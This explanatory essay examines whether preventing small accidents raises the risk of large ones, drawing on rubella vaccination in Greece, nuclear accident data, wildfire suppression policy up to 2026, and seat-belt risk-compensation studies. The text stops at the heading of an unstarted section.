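# Suppressing small accidents and the loss of warning signals in risky systems

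## The argument and its premises

People who manage risky systems, such as forests, flood plains, banks and power grids, spend much of their effort preventing minor failures. This usually makes everyone safer, but writers in ecology, engineering, finance and public health have argued that it can make a rare and much worse failure more likely or more damaging.

Something like this happened with rubella in Greece. Rubella is usually mild, but a woman who catches it early in pregnancy may miscarry or have a baby with congenital rubella syndrome, which can damage hearing, sight and the heart. Greek doctors began vaccinating one-year-olds in about 1975, but through the 1980s they reached fewer than half of them. That slowed the virus without stopping it, so a growing number of girls reached adulthood having had neither the vaccine nor the disease. In *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence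 after immunisation in Greece* (1999), Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam found that the share of pregnant women in Athens without immunity rose from 12% in the early 1970s to 36% in 1990–91. The 1993 epidemic had fewer notified cases than the 1983 epidemic, but a higher rate of infection among people aged 15 or more. It left 25 babies with confirmed congenital rubella, probably the largest such outbreak in the country since 1950. Greece kept no register of the syndrome, and doctors probably missed cases after earlier epidemics, but Panagiotopoulos and colleagues think it unlikely that an outbreak this large would have gone unmentioned.

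A *small accident* is a failure whose harm is limited and recoverable, judged against the worst the same system could do. A *large accident* is a failure near that worst, and it may be irreversible. Researchers who count accidents generally prefer a fixed threshold, which suits that purpose. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), a statistical history of nuclear accidents, includes any event at a nuclear facility that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. But the argument about backfiring concerns a trade between small and large accidents in one system, so it is more useful to judge size against that system's own worst case. A $20 million repair bill is small for a nuclear plant but would bankrupt a bakery.

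*Suppression* means preventing small accidents or stopping them early. Concealing a leak is not suppression, because the leak still happened. In the Greek case, an ordinary childhood infection is the small accident, a congenital case is the large one, and vaccination is the suppression.

### What a small accident does besides harm

A small accident can reduce a *stored hazard*, meaning a stock of potential harm that builds up unless something depletes it. Forest fuel is the usual example, and debt is another. In Greece the stock consisted of women without immunity. Before the vaccine, a girl who caught rubella at eight left that stock for good after a few days of rash and fever.

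A small accident can also give a *warning signal*, which is evidence about how likely or how bad a large accident would be, and create *corrective pressure*, which is the motive to repair or restrain a system that has just failed. The two often arrive together but are separate. Engineers may know about a fault for years and get no money to fix it until it causes harm. A family may learn nothing new about a river from frequent shallow floods, yet the floods give them a good reason to build elsewhere. Both the warning and the pressure worked in the 1950s, when operators lost control of the chain reaction in EBR-I, a very small test reactor in the Idaho desert. According to Wheatley and colleagues, that accident led to a mandatory design principle that, in later power reactors, a rise in power must itself tend to slow the reaction.

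Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, make a more general case using simulations of a lake, a fishery and a cattle range. In the lake model, the water stays clear while phosphorus inflow is below about 1.47 grams per square metre a year and turns stably murky above 1.84. A manager who offsets recent shocks to the inflow gets steadier water from year to year but larger slow swings, and a long run of bad years can push the lake over a threshold that one bad year would not. The simulated lake therefore lost its clear water at a lower average inflow than it did without the smoothing. Ecologists also treat rising variability as a sign that a lake is nearing a threshold, and a manager who suppresses the variability makes that sign unreliable. Carpenter and colleagues add that moderate stress can make a system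 hardier, so that a sheltered one copes worse with an unfamiliar shock.

This evidence comes from three models, and a poor year for water quality is only loosely an accident. The evidence establishes that the effect can occur in plausible systems, but not how often it occurs in real ones.

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument that suppression backfires in some particular system has four premises:

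1. Small accidents in this system run down a stored hazard, give a warning signal or create corrective pressure.
2. Suppression removes that benefit along with the accidents.
3. Nothing else supplies the same benefit.
4. The harm added by large accidents exceeds the harm that suppression prevents.

All four premises have to hold for the argument to work, but people who make it tend to focus on the stored hazard or the lost warning and say little about the others.

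Whether suppressing small accidents backfires depends a good deal on how people do it. A factory that mops up every oil leak prevents falls but keeps its failing pump. If it replaces the pump instead, it also prevents whatever the pump would have done next. Industrial safety has a long tradition of expecting the second outcome, best known from Heinrich's "accident triangle", which has many minor injuries at the base, few deaths at the top and the same unsafe conditions underneath both. *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) offers statistical support from American injury data. It finds that severity in every occupational category follows a power law, a smooth curve on which accidents become rarer in a regular way as they become worse. The paper infers that minor and major injuries have common causes, in which case reducing the minor ones should also reduce the major ones.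 A smooth curve is rather weak evidence for a common cause, since quite different causes can add up to one. But where minor and major accidents do share a cause, and suppression works by removing it, the backfire argument does not apply.

The easiest premise to overlook is that nothing else supplies the benefit. A vaccinated child becomes immune without falling ill, so vaccination reduces the number of susceptible people, as infection used to. The Greek programme went wrong for the girls who were not vaccinated and who, because the virus was spreading more slowly, were not infected either. If enough children had been vaccinated, there would have been little stored hazard.

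### Four conclusions that are easy to confuse

A forester or bank regulator who reports that "the events we get now are more severe" may be making one or more of four claims: that severe events make up a larger share of all events, that they have become more frequent or worse, that total expected harm has risen, and that managers should therefore allow small accidents. Each claim after the first needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

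Preventing mild events raises the severe share of those that remain, even if severe events become no more frequent. If 90 of 100 events are mild and 10 are severe, preventing 80 of the mild ones raises the severe share from 10% to 50%, though there are still only 10 severe events. This is the *selection effect*: the average event looks worse because mild events have left the sample. Anyone who sees only the remaining events, such as a fire crew called to blazes that escaped early control, will think the world is getting more dangerous even as total harm falls.

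Wheatley and colleagues compared nuclear accidents costing more than $20 million before and after 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the extreme end of the cost distribution became much heavier. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in their database. They conclude that moderate accidents were suppressed while extreme ones became more frequent, and they call this a well-known pattern in complex engineering.

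The shift in the distribution is clear enough, but the claim about frequency is less well supported. A distribution of damage describes how bad an accident is once it has happened. The number of extreme accidents also depends on how many accidents there are, and the number per reactor fell over the same decades. The evidence for the heavy tail comes from a handful of disasters. Wheatley and colleagues themselves point out that the industry may have begun reporting more of its smaller accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median even if safety had not changed.

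A rise in large accidents does not show that total harm has risen, because the reduction in harm from small accidents may be larger. Even if total harm has risen, it does not follow that anyone should let small accidents happen, since there are other remedies. Lambach, Silal and colleagues (2024), in *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee*, note that Greece, and Costa Rica, where the same thing may have happened, prevented further congenital cases by vaccinating more people, without having to bring back childhood rubella. Even Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, an early and influential critique of over-controlling ecosystems, ask managers to keep "critical types and ranges" of natural variation, which is much narrower than leaving ecosystems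 alone. Whether anyone may permit harm to some people for the sake of others is a separate ethical question.

The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb combines several of these claims in an interview, The Global Observatory's *Risk and Robustness* (2014): "You don't avoid having big fires by avoiding small fires." This is a fair warning against taking safety for granted. But Taleb goes further and says that the more people compress small variations, the more they can cause a crash. That is a claim about frequency, and anyone who applies it to a system needs evidence from that system.

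### The break-even condition

The premise about total harm can be put as a formula. Motter and Yang (2017), in *The Unfolding and Control of Network Cascades*, define the risk of a cascade, a failure that spreads from one part of a network to the rest, as its probability multiplied by its cost. They recommend the measure for exactly the situation in which suppressing frequent cascades makes rare, very large ones likelier. In the same spirit, let suppression prevent *n* small accidents a year that cost *s* each, and let it raise the yearly probability of a large accident, costing *L*, by Δ*p*. Suppression backfires if

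Δ*p* × *L* > *n* × *s*.

Suppose ten small accidents a year do 1 unit of damage each, and a large one does 2,000. Preventing the small ones avoids 10 units a year. If doing so raises the yearly probability of the large one by half a percentage point, say from 1% to 1.5%, expected damage rises by 0.005 × 2,000 = 10 units, which cancels the gain. A larger increase makes suppression harmful overall. Suppression can also be harmful if the probability stays the same but the large accident becomes more severe. At a steady 1% a year, an increase in its damage from 2,000 to 3,000 also adds 10 units a year.

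The result depends heavily on how much a large accident costs. If it cost only 50, its yearly probability would have to rise by 20 percentage points before the added losses outweighed the savings from suppression, and somebody would surely notice. If it cost 2,000, a rise of half a percentage point would be enough, and might go unnoticed. That rise means one extra large accident every 200 years on average, so a fifty-year record would contain no extra accident more than three times out of four, while the savings would appear in every annual report. Neither a clean record nor a single disaster is therefore good evidence of whether suppression backfired. Engineering models are not a reliable substitute for the record. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) accept that history cannot give reliable estimates of most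 extreme technological risks, but show that the models used instead have underestimated nuclear losses by a wide margin.

Critics of suppression must show that it makes a large accident more likely, and the size of *L* does not help them show this. If *L* is large enough, a safety measure that raises the probability even slightly does more harm than good. But this does not rule out every safety measure in a system that could fail catastrophically, because a small Δ*p* may just as well be negative. Replacing the factory's pump made large accidents less likely, and in that case a huge *L* counts in favour of suppression. *L* can also be hard to estimate. Wheatley and colleagues put the average yearly loss from nuclear accidents at about $1.5 billion if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, and at about $5.5 billion if something ten times worse can.

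The condition leaves out the money spent on suppression, so a measure that meets it may still not be worth buying. Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size treats one loss of 2,000 as equal to 2,000 losses of 1, which is wrong if people can recover from the small losses but not the large one. The sum also ignores who gets hurt. In Greece, children benefited by being spared a rash, while the harm fell on the babies of women whom the programme had missed. The condition also leaves out timing. In some of the rubella models that Lambach and colleagues reviewed, congenital cases fall as soon as vaccination begins and come back only ten or fifteen years later.

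### Where the burden of proof lies

Most safety measures do not backfire. Rubella vaccination went wrong in Greece but has been a large success elsewhere. Dahlke, Dautel and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Toward Rubella and Congenital Rubella Syndrome Elimination*, estimate that congenital cases worldwide fell from about 101,000 in 2012 to 27,000 in 2024, while the share of infants receiving the vaccine rose from 39% to 73%. Anyone who argues that a particular measure backfires therefore has to show that each premise holds for that system.

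Assuming that an intervention will backfire can also do harm. From 2000 the World Health Organization advised countries to introduce the rubella vaccine only if they could reach 80% of children with measles vaccine, to avoid repeating what had happened in Greece. By the end of 2023, 19 countries still did not use it. Those countries had an estimated 24,000 congenital cases in 2019, three quarters of the world's total, according to *Estimated Current and Future Congenital Rubella Syndrome Incidence* (Lebo, Vynnycky and colleagues, 2025). Newer modelling then weakened the case for the 80% threshold. Early models had assumed that each case would infect between five and twelve other people in a population with no immunity, but recent estimates for most of the regions concerned are nearer two or three. Partial coverage is more effective against a virus that spreads less easily. In Nigeria, the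 modelled coverage needed to avoid a backfire was below 80% in every state, though congenital cases would still rise after a decade in some northern states if they relied on routine vaccination alone.

In September 2024 the organization's advisers dropped the threshold, calling it "overly conservative and no longer warranted", Health Policy Watch reported. Lebo and colleagues estimate that introducing the vaccine in all 19 countries, with campaigns to vaccinate older children, would prevent about 986,000 of slightly more than a million congenital cases over thirty years. Nine of the 19 had already met the old threshold by the end of 2023, so the rule cannot explain the whole delay. The other ten had a standing reason to wait, which was the risk of a backfire that researchers have perhaps seen twice.

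## Wildfire: fuel build-up and the selection of severe fires

People who argue that suppression backfires usually have wildfire in mind. In 1935 the U.S. Forest Service told its crews to put out every new fire by ten o'clock the next morning. Chaney (2026), in *Full fire suppression by 10 a.m. Outdated rule returns — sort of*, traces this "10 a.m. rule" to a series of catastrophic fires early in the twentieth century. Chaney concludes that the rule backfired because debris that small fires would have burned stayed in the forest and fed bigger ones. The Service began letting some fires burn in 1971, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (2026). It went back to fighting all fires in 2026.

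Putting out mild fires can make the average fire more severe in two ways. Fuel that does not burn today is still there for a later fire, which then burns hotter and is harder to put out. Fire scientists call this the *suppression paradox*. The *suppression bias* needs no extra fuel at all. Crews can easily put out a fire creeping through damp undergrowth, but can do very little about one running through the treetops in a gale, so the fires that escape them are mostly severe. (Severity here means how much of the vegetation a fire kills, which is a separate matter from how much ground it covers.)

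The paradox takes decades to develop and lasts until something removes the fuel, whereas the bias begins with the first fire that a crew puts out and would vanish as soon as crews stopped. The paradox can also make a large fire worse than it would otherwise have been. The bias is only the selection effect in forests, so it raises the severe share of fires without making any fire worse, even if no extra trees burn.

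### A simulation of the bias

The bias is hard to measure in the field because people fight at least some fires almost everywhere. So Mark Kreider, a research fellow at the Forest Service, and colleagues simulated it in 2024. Kreider summarises the work in the Northern Rockies Fire Science Network's *Fire suppression biases fires to be more extreme* (2026).

The model starts a fire on a random day of a 150-day season, assigns it a sequence of daily wind and moisture values, and lets it grow as an ellipse across a uniform slope. It then repeats the fire, with the same weather and fuel, under five policies. One leaves the fire alone. Three are called "regressive", by analogy with taxation, because they suppress the mildest fires most. Under these policies, crews arrive after four hours, two hours or one hour and try to put the fire out. If they fail, they slow its spread, but they have less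 effect the more intensely it burns and almost none above a certain intensity. Under the fifth policy, called "progressive", crews do not attack a new fire, but they suppress it more strongly as it becomes more intense, up to the same limit.

Kreider's team did this for a thousand fires at each of 25 levels of dryness, then at each of 25 levels of fuel, and repeated it all 40 times, for a total of ten million simulated fires. Each range represented 240 years of change in the forests of western North America.

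The team scored severity from 0 (unburned) to 3. The most aggressive policy raised the average by about 0.2 points compared with no suppression, and more than doubled the share of a typical fire that burned at high severity. The team calculated that an unsuppressed forest would take about 102 years to reach the same average through a drying climate alone, and about the same time through fuel build-up alone. Progressive suppression lowered severity slightly, equivalent to reversing 17 years of drying or 14 years of fuel build-up. Under the most aggressive policy, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the area burned, close to the 98% in US records. With no suppression, the largest 1% accounted for 4%.

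The 102-year figure depends on how fast the team assumed forests dry out and fuel builds up. The drying rate comes from a high-emissions climate scenario, so with slower warming the same 0.2 points would correspond to more years. The fuel rate comes from estimates of dead wood. Some unburned forests also fill with young trees, which carry flames into the canopy, so these forests might reach the same severity much sooner.

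The simulation also measured how fast the area burned each year grows as conditions worsen:

| Policy | Doubling time as the climate dries | Doubling time as fuel builds up |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 39 years | 94 years |
| Most aggressive suppression | 14 years | 19 years |
| Progressive suppression | 44 years | 133 years |

Crews can control most fires in ordinary conditions, so extra dryness mainly adds fires that they cannot control. With suppression, the area burned therefore rises steeply, but from a much lower starting point than without it. Suppose fires burn 1,000 hectares a year in an unsuppressed forest and 100 in a heavily suppressed one. After 39 years of drying, they burn 2,000 hectares a year in the first and about 690 in the second. The area burned has grown much faster in the suppressed forest but is still about a third of the area burned in the unsuppressed one.

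Suppression reduces the total area burned, as the Northern Rockies Fire Science Network brief acknowledges. The model could hardly have shown otherwise, because suppression in it can stop or slow a fire but never enlarge it, and no fire affects the fuel available to later ones. The paradox is therefore absent by design. Kreider's team reasonably points out that this makes the model's estimate of severity conservative, since a real suppressed forest would also accumulate fuel. But the simulation then supports only the weakest of the four claims about backfiring, that severe events make up a larger share of the total. An argument that suppression causes more severe fires, or more harm overall, has to rely on the paradox.

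The bias may still do some harm of its own. Mild fires thin out young trees and leave living ones nearby to reseed the ground, while severe fires often do neither. People who see only disastrous fires are also less likely to support letting any burn. These harms come mostly from losing useful fires rather than from having more destructive ones.

### Fuel in a dry pine forest

Dry pine forests that used to burn often, such as the one on Mount Trumbull, a wilderness in northern Arizona, offer the best conditions for the paradox. *Resource objective wildfires shifted forest structure and fuels toward pre-fire-exclusion conditions* (Roccaforte, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) uses tree rings and dead wood to reconstruct the forest as it stood in 1870. It then had about 62 trees per hectare, nearly all of them ponderosa pines, and for nearly three centuries a fairly widespread fire had burned there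 about every nine and a half years. After the fires mostly stopped, the forest grew denser, and by 1999 it had 1,223 trees per hectare, three quarters of them less than 20 centimetres thick.

The fires stopped when American settlers arrived, 65 years before the 10 a.m. rule, so federal firefighting cannot have caused all of this. In some other southwestern pine forests, livestock had already reduced fires by eating the grass that carried them.

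Lightning started fires on Mount Trumbull in 2012 and 2019, and both times managers let them burn under supervision. By 2023 the number of trees had halved. The 2019 fire crossed most of the ground that had burned in 2012, and its severity there averaged 0.36 on the 0-to-3 scale, 60% lower than the 0.90 average where there had been no recent fire. This is close to a direct observation of a small accident reducing a stored hazard. The ground that burned in 2012 was not randomly selected, so differences in terrain may explain part of the gap, and a 60% reduction is probably at the high end of what to expect. Eisner (2026), in *New burn bans and Trump's battle with immigration and DEI*, cites research on California's 2020 fires that found severity averaged about 16% lower in previously burned areas.

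The Mount Trumbull fires also did damage. Of the pines that predated 1870 and were still alive in 1999, 59% had died by 2023, and old trees take centuries to replace. Nearly a quarter had died by 2006, before either fire, and Roccaforte and colleagues think that drought had left the others less able to survive one. The forest still has about ten times as many trees as it had in 1870, so two fires were far from enough to reverse the build-up from more than a century with very few fires. Mount Trumbull is also a remote wilderness with hardly any buildings to lose, so its results give little idea of whether letting fires burn near a town would do more good than harm.

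### Chaparral, where the fuel argument is weak

Ecologists have argued for decades about whether the paradox applies to chaparral, the dense shrubland that covers much of southern California's hills. Minnich and Franco-Vizcaíno (2009), in *A probabilistic view of chaparral and forest fire regimes*, argue that it does. They compare southern California with Baja California, in Mexico, where people have put out few or no fires. In Baja, fires spread for months in ordinary summer and autumn weather and leave a patchwork of old and young brush that resists very large fires. North of the border, crews put out most fires early, so the patches of old brush have grown larger and extensive burning now happens mainly in rare spells of extreme weather. Minnich and Franco-Vizcaíno therefore describe both the paradox and the bias, and regard them as inseparable.

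Keeley and Zedler (2009), in *Large, high-intensity fire events in southern California shrublands*, reviewed more than 100 nineteenth-century newspaper reports and found large, intense fires long before organised firefighting. One burned 24,100 hectares near Los Angeles in 1878. Another, the Santiago Canyon Fire of 1889, was in their view the largest in California's history. They found no significant change over 130 years in how often fires exceeded 10,000 hectares. Much of what burned in recent fires was often young brush, so a patchwork of young and old brush would be an unreliable barrier. Half of the region's eight largest recorded fires had occurred in the five years before they wrote, but they think extreme drought is a more likely cause than old brush.

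Minnich has questioned the size of the 1878 fire because the tree scars he studied showed no trace of it. Keeley and Zedler reply that those trees stood outside its perimeter. The comparison with Baja also has problems. Minnich's original comparison covered nine years, according to USGS's *Fire Mosaics in Southern California and Baja California* (2011), a short record for events this rare. The hot, dry Santa Ana winds that drive southern California's worst fires also do not seem to blow in the same way everywhere south of the border.

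Keeley and Zedler have the stronger argument about fuel. The patchwork theory holds only if very large fires are a modern development, and they are not. But this does not count against the suppression bias, which does not depend on large fires becoming more common. In chaparral, then, suppression seems to provide its benefits without the added risk.

When the Palisades Fire burned into Los Angeles in January 2025, in winds of 80 miles an hour, Keeley told LAist that wind matters far more than fuel in such conditions. The Los Angeles Times article *Could brush clearance have helped slow the spread of the Palisades fire* (2025) contrasts that fire with those in the Sierra Nevada and the forests of northern California, where trees and brush that built up over decades of suppression often feed large blazes. Keeley and Zedler agree that the fuel argument applies to ponderosa pine forests, but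 they object that people have applied it to places where it does not hold. Other ecologists make the same objection about Canada's northern forests, where fires naturally burn through the treetops.

### When managers let a fire burn

A mild fire that is left to burn can become severe. Lightning started the Tamarack Fire on a rocky ridge in a California wilderness on 4 July 2021, and for twelve days it covered less than a hectare. The Forest Service monitored it and sent a crew only on the morning of 16 July, when forecasters expected high winds. By that evening the fire had burned more than 4,400 hectares. It eventually burned 27,776 hectares, destroyed 25 structures and forced more than 2,000 people to leave their homes.

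Many people blamed an unofficial policy of letting fires burn for the good of the forest. But the reasons the managers recorded were that the ridge was dangerous for crews and that there seemed to be little of value nearby. Other fires also needed the same crews. The managers did note that a fire might benefit the forest, but only as a by-product.

Forest Service researchers then examined 940 large lightning fires from 2009 to 2020 and found 32 that resembled the Tamarack Fire, according to the agency's *Researchers put the “let burn” narrative to the test*. Those 32 caused 61.6% of all the damage to structures, but managers had intended only six of them to benefit the land, and those six destroyed four structures in total. One fire in 2012 destroyed 254 structures, and its managers had reported full suppression throughout.

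This is decent evidence that fires of this kind are not the usual cause of home losses, and weaker evidence that letting fires burn is safe. The count includes only the six fires that behaved like the Tamarack Fire, not every fire that managers had let burn, and managers tend to choose remote places where there is little to destroy. Destroyed structures are also an incomplete measure of harm. Two of the six, the Pole Creek and Bald Mountain fires in Utah in 2018, forced more than 4,000 people out of their homes.

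The Dragon Bravo Fire, which lightning started on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon in July 2025, was more destructive. The National Park Service tried to confine it for about a week, until strong winds carried it past the crews' lines and it destroyed the historic Grand Canyon Lodge. The Park Service gave conflicting accounts of its strategy. The standard federal report form contributes to this sort of confusion because it offers managers four strategies to choose from, and their choice does not show their motive. A manager who holds back because a slope is too dangerous may tick the same box as one who wants the undergrowth to burn. That makes it hard for anyone, including critics, to work out how often deliberate burning goes wrong.

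After a bad fire, political pressure favors suppression. In August 2021, with the Tamarack Fire still burning, the Forest Service ruled out managing fires for the good of the land for the rest of the season. The Salt Lake Tribune quotes Johanna Nosal, who worked for the Service for 15 years, as saying that nearly every administration had at least one year like that. Managers whose fires escape get news coverage, while the lack of a fire that a forest needed goes unreported.

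### The return to full suppression in 2026

In January 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the firefighters of four agencies into a new U.S. Wildland Fire Service. On 8 April he ordered "the presumption of a full suppression strategy" for every wildfire on the department's land, according to *Burgum’s wildfire mandate* (Richards, 2026). Fire officials, rather than land managers, now make the final decision about letting a fire burn for the good of the land. Later that month, the U.S. Forest Service's *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026) also put every unplanned fire in the national forests under full suppression.

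In the letter, the Service's chief, Tom Schultz, calls fire "a natural and necessary part of our landscapes". He argues for fighting it anyway because forecasters expected a hard year, and because intense fires endanger crews and towns and cost taxpayers a great deal. He adds that in 2025 the national forests had their highest number of fire starts since 2016, yet the area burned was close to half the ten-year average. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one year, and weather can easily halve or double the area burned. Schultz denies having revived the 10 a.m. rule, saying that crews have no deadline and may hold a fire from a distance when a direct attack is too dangerous.

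The letter also promises to keep clearing fuel and setting prescribed fires, which are planned burns in chosen weather. If crews did enough of both, this work would provide the benefit of small wildfires, and the argument that suppression backfires would fail. But they do not seem to be doing enough. Eisner reports that in 2025 the Forest Service burned only about half the area it burned in 2023 or 2024.

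Critics doubt that the policy can achieve much. *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly* (Bellisle and Brown, 2026) reports that the four agencies that lost their firefighters had already been putting out 98% of their fires, and that many of the rest grow too fast or are too remote to stop. David Calkin, a former Forest Service researcher, said in the article that "the fire paradox is not beatable", because every success leaves more fuel for the next fire. The Forest Service has about 11,800 firefighters. Bobbie Scopa, who fought fires for 45 years, estimated in The Salt Lake Tribune that full suppression would take another 30,000 to 40,000 federal firefighters and would still fail.

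Others objected to the danger to firefighters. In June a fast-moving fire in Colorado overran a federal helicopter crew and killed four of its members. Timothy Ingalsbee, a fire ecologist and former federal firefighter, asked why the crew had been fighting the fire if only remote shrubs were at stake. Officials had not said what the crew was trying to protect.

Fighting every fire during a drought is consistent with Kreider's results. Progressive suppression means fighting fires hardest when they burn most intensely, and Schultz defended the policy in August partly on those grounds, saying it was the wrong time of year to let fires achieve other objectives. But the April orders apply equally to fires started by lightning in a damp week, when burning would do the most good at the least risk.

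The season went badly across much of the West, although California had an unusually quiet summer. From 18 July the country was at its highest level of firefighting readiness, but some requests for crews and engines still went unfilled. In Oregon, more than 2.5 million acres (about a million hectares) burned, well above the 2024 record of 1.9 million (KEPW – Whole Community News, *Record-breaking fire season comes to a close*, 2026). Fires there destroyed dozens of homes and killed two men working on the fires, and firefighting costs passed $235 million (OPB, *Fewer fires, record damage*, 2026). In Utah, more than 1,200 fires burned over 560,000 acres (Sandor, *More than 560,000 acres burned during Utah’s recent wildfire season*, 2026).

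Oregon's combination of fewer fires and record damage does not prove that the new policy backfired. The state had come out of the winter with record-low snowpack, and lightning storms followed. The suppression bias does not explain the lower count, because a fire that crews put out within the hour still counts as a fire. Fuel also builds up too slowly for one season of suppression to matter. At the rate in Kreider's model, a year of suppression adds about 0.3% to the dead wood on a typical forest floor, and thirty years would add about 10%.

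## Risk compensation on roads and behind levees

On roads and flood plains, the added danger comes from how people respond to being protected, whereas fuel builds up in a forest whatever anyone thinks about fire. *Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a protection has made each risky act less dangerous. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and a town with a levee may build on land that used to flood. In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund described risk compensation as people choosing to "use up" the extra safety. Writers have since applied the idea beyond cars, including to AI developers, who might respond to better safety tools by building riskier systems.

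### How much extra risk cancels a protection

Laboratory estimates suggest that seat belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in a crash, according to a survey cited in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003). If a device cut the harm from each risky act by 40%, drivers would have to take 67% more risks to lose the whole benefit, because 1.67 × 0.6 = 1. In general, a protection that cuts harm by a fraction *r* loses its whole benefit when risky acts rise by *r*/(1 − *r*). People can therefore cancel a weak protection much more easily than a strong one, since it takes an 11% rise in risky acts to offset a 10% cut in harm and a 300% rise to offset a 75% cut.

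The table shows the harm to users of the 40% device and to bystanders it does not protect. Each group starts at 100.

| Rise in risky acts | Offset | Harm to users | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60 | 100 |
| 25% | Partial | 75 | 125 |
| 67% | Full | 100 | 167 |
| 100% | More than full | 120 | 200 |

Any extra risk that drivers take because of a safety device endangers bystanders, whom the device doesn't protect, so total harm can return to its old level while users are still safer than before. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 people a year died inside vehicles on American roads and about 5,000 died outside them. If a device cut the risk of death by 40% for everyone inside, and riskier driving increased the danger to everyone in the same proportion, a 54% increase would bring total deaths back to where they started. Because that is a large increase, evidence that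 drivers compensate is not enough to show that a safety measure has failed.

### Peltzman's claim and Wilde's stronger one

In the late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without these rules, compared it with the actual rate, and found no benefit. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died.

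This is a claim of full offset, so it would be false if the rules reduced total deaths. Partial compensation would still be possible. Evidence against that would also have to show that neither crashes nor deaths outside cars had risen.

Other economists soon disputed the finding. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but far too little to cancel the engineering gains. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with better data and found little or no compensation. These studies share a weakness with Peltzman's, because a national rule takes effect everywhere at once and its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes in the same years. Peltzman still defended the result in a 2016 interview that Chicago Booth Review headlined *Sam Peltzman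 thinks you should belt*.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with his theory of *risk homeostasis*, which holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay at it. Clemson University's *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* compares this to a thermostat holding a room at a set temperature. On this view, a seat belt cannot make drivers safer in the long run unless they also come to want less risk.

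A lasting fall in risk per hour of driving would refute Wilde's theory if the level of risk people want stayed the same. But nobody can observe that level directly, so whenever risk falls, a defender can say that the level people want must have fallen too. Wilde recommended rewarding people for avoiding accidents, and reported that two American mines that did so cut the days lost to accidents to about 11% and 2% of their earlier levels. The results are impressive, but anyone who thinks incentives work would have expected an improvement, whether or not people adjust their behavior to keep risk at a target level.

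### Seat-belt laws

American states began requiring seat belts at different times, starting in December 1984, which gave Cohen and Einav something closer to an experiment. They gathered rates of belt use for the 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 1983 to 1997 and examined how deaths changed when a law raised belt use. "Primary" laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised use by about 22 percentage points. "Secondary" laws, which let police fine only drivers already stopped for something else, raised it by about half as much.

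Each extra percentage point of seat belt use saved about 136 lives a year. If belted drivers had compensated by driving less carefully, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should have died, since a driver's belt affects them only by changing how the driver behaves. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant increase in these deaths.

Cohen and Einav also showed why some earlier researchers had come to believe in compensation. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison across states links higher seat belt use to more deaths, both inside and outside cars. When they compared each state with its own past, higher use was linked to fewer deaths.

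Cohen and Einav's result was not significant, but with only 5,000 deaths a year to study, they could have missed some compensation. At the pessimistic end of a 95% range based on their standard error, raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would cause around 280 extra deaths a year outside cars. They expected the same increase to save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives, so even those deaths would offset only part of the benefit. In one version of their analysis, deaths outside cars were about 9% higher after a primary law, and they could not explain why.

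Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the study and extended it to 2019. Primary laws were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants, while the estimates for secondary laws were smaller and depended on the statistical method. The unexplained 9% was no longer statistically significant in the longer dataset, and most of their other estimates also showed no rise in deaths outside cars. When they weighted states by population, however, three of four estimates showed a significant rise in these deaths after a state upgraded from a secondary to a primary law. Some drivers may well have compensated, but far too little to support Peltzman's conclusion.

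The timing of the fall in deaths fits poorly with Wilde's theory. If drivers gradually returned to a target level of risk, the benefit of a seat belt law should fade as they got used to their belts. In one of the analyses by Anderson and colleagues, deaths per mile among vehicle occupants fell by about 5% in the year a primary law took effect, and were nearly 9% lower after four or more years. Belted drivers could still have kept their risk per hour constant by driving about 9% faster, but the extra speed should have killed more pedestrians, and there is little sign that it did.

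Some individual drivers do compensate. In a Dutch experiment described in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, people who never normally wore seat belts agreed to wear them, then drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. These are the people a seat-belt law is meant to reach. However, they were wearing belts at the researchers' request for a test, and the effect may fade as drivers get used to them. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) report strong compensation in Italy after a new penalty-points licence cut seat-belt offences by 68% but had little effect on other offences. Accidents also fell by 10%, which is hard to reconcile with a general turn to reckless driving. The study also covers a single national reform, so it has the same weakness as Peltzman's data.

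### Bicycle helmets and stability control

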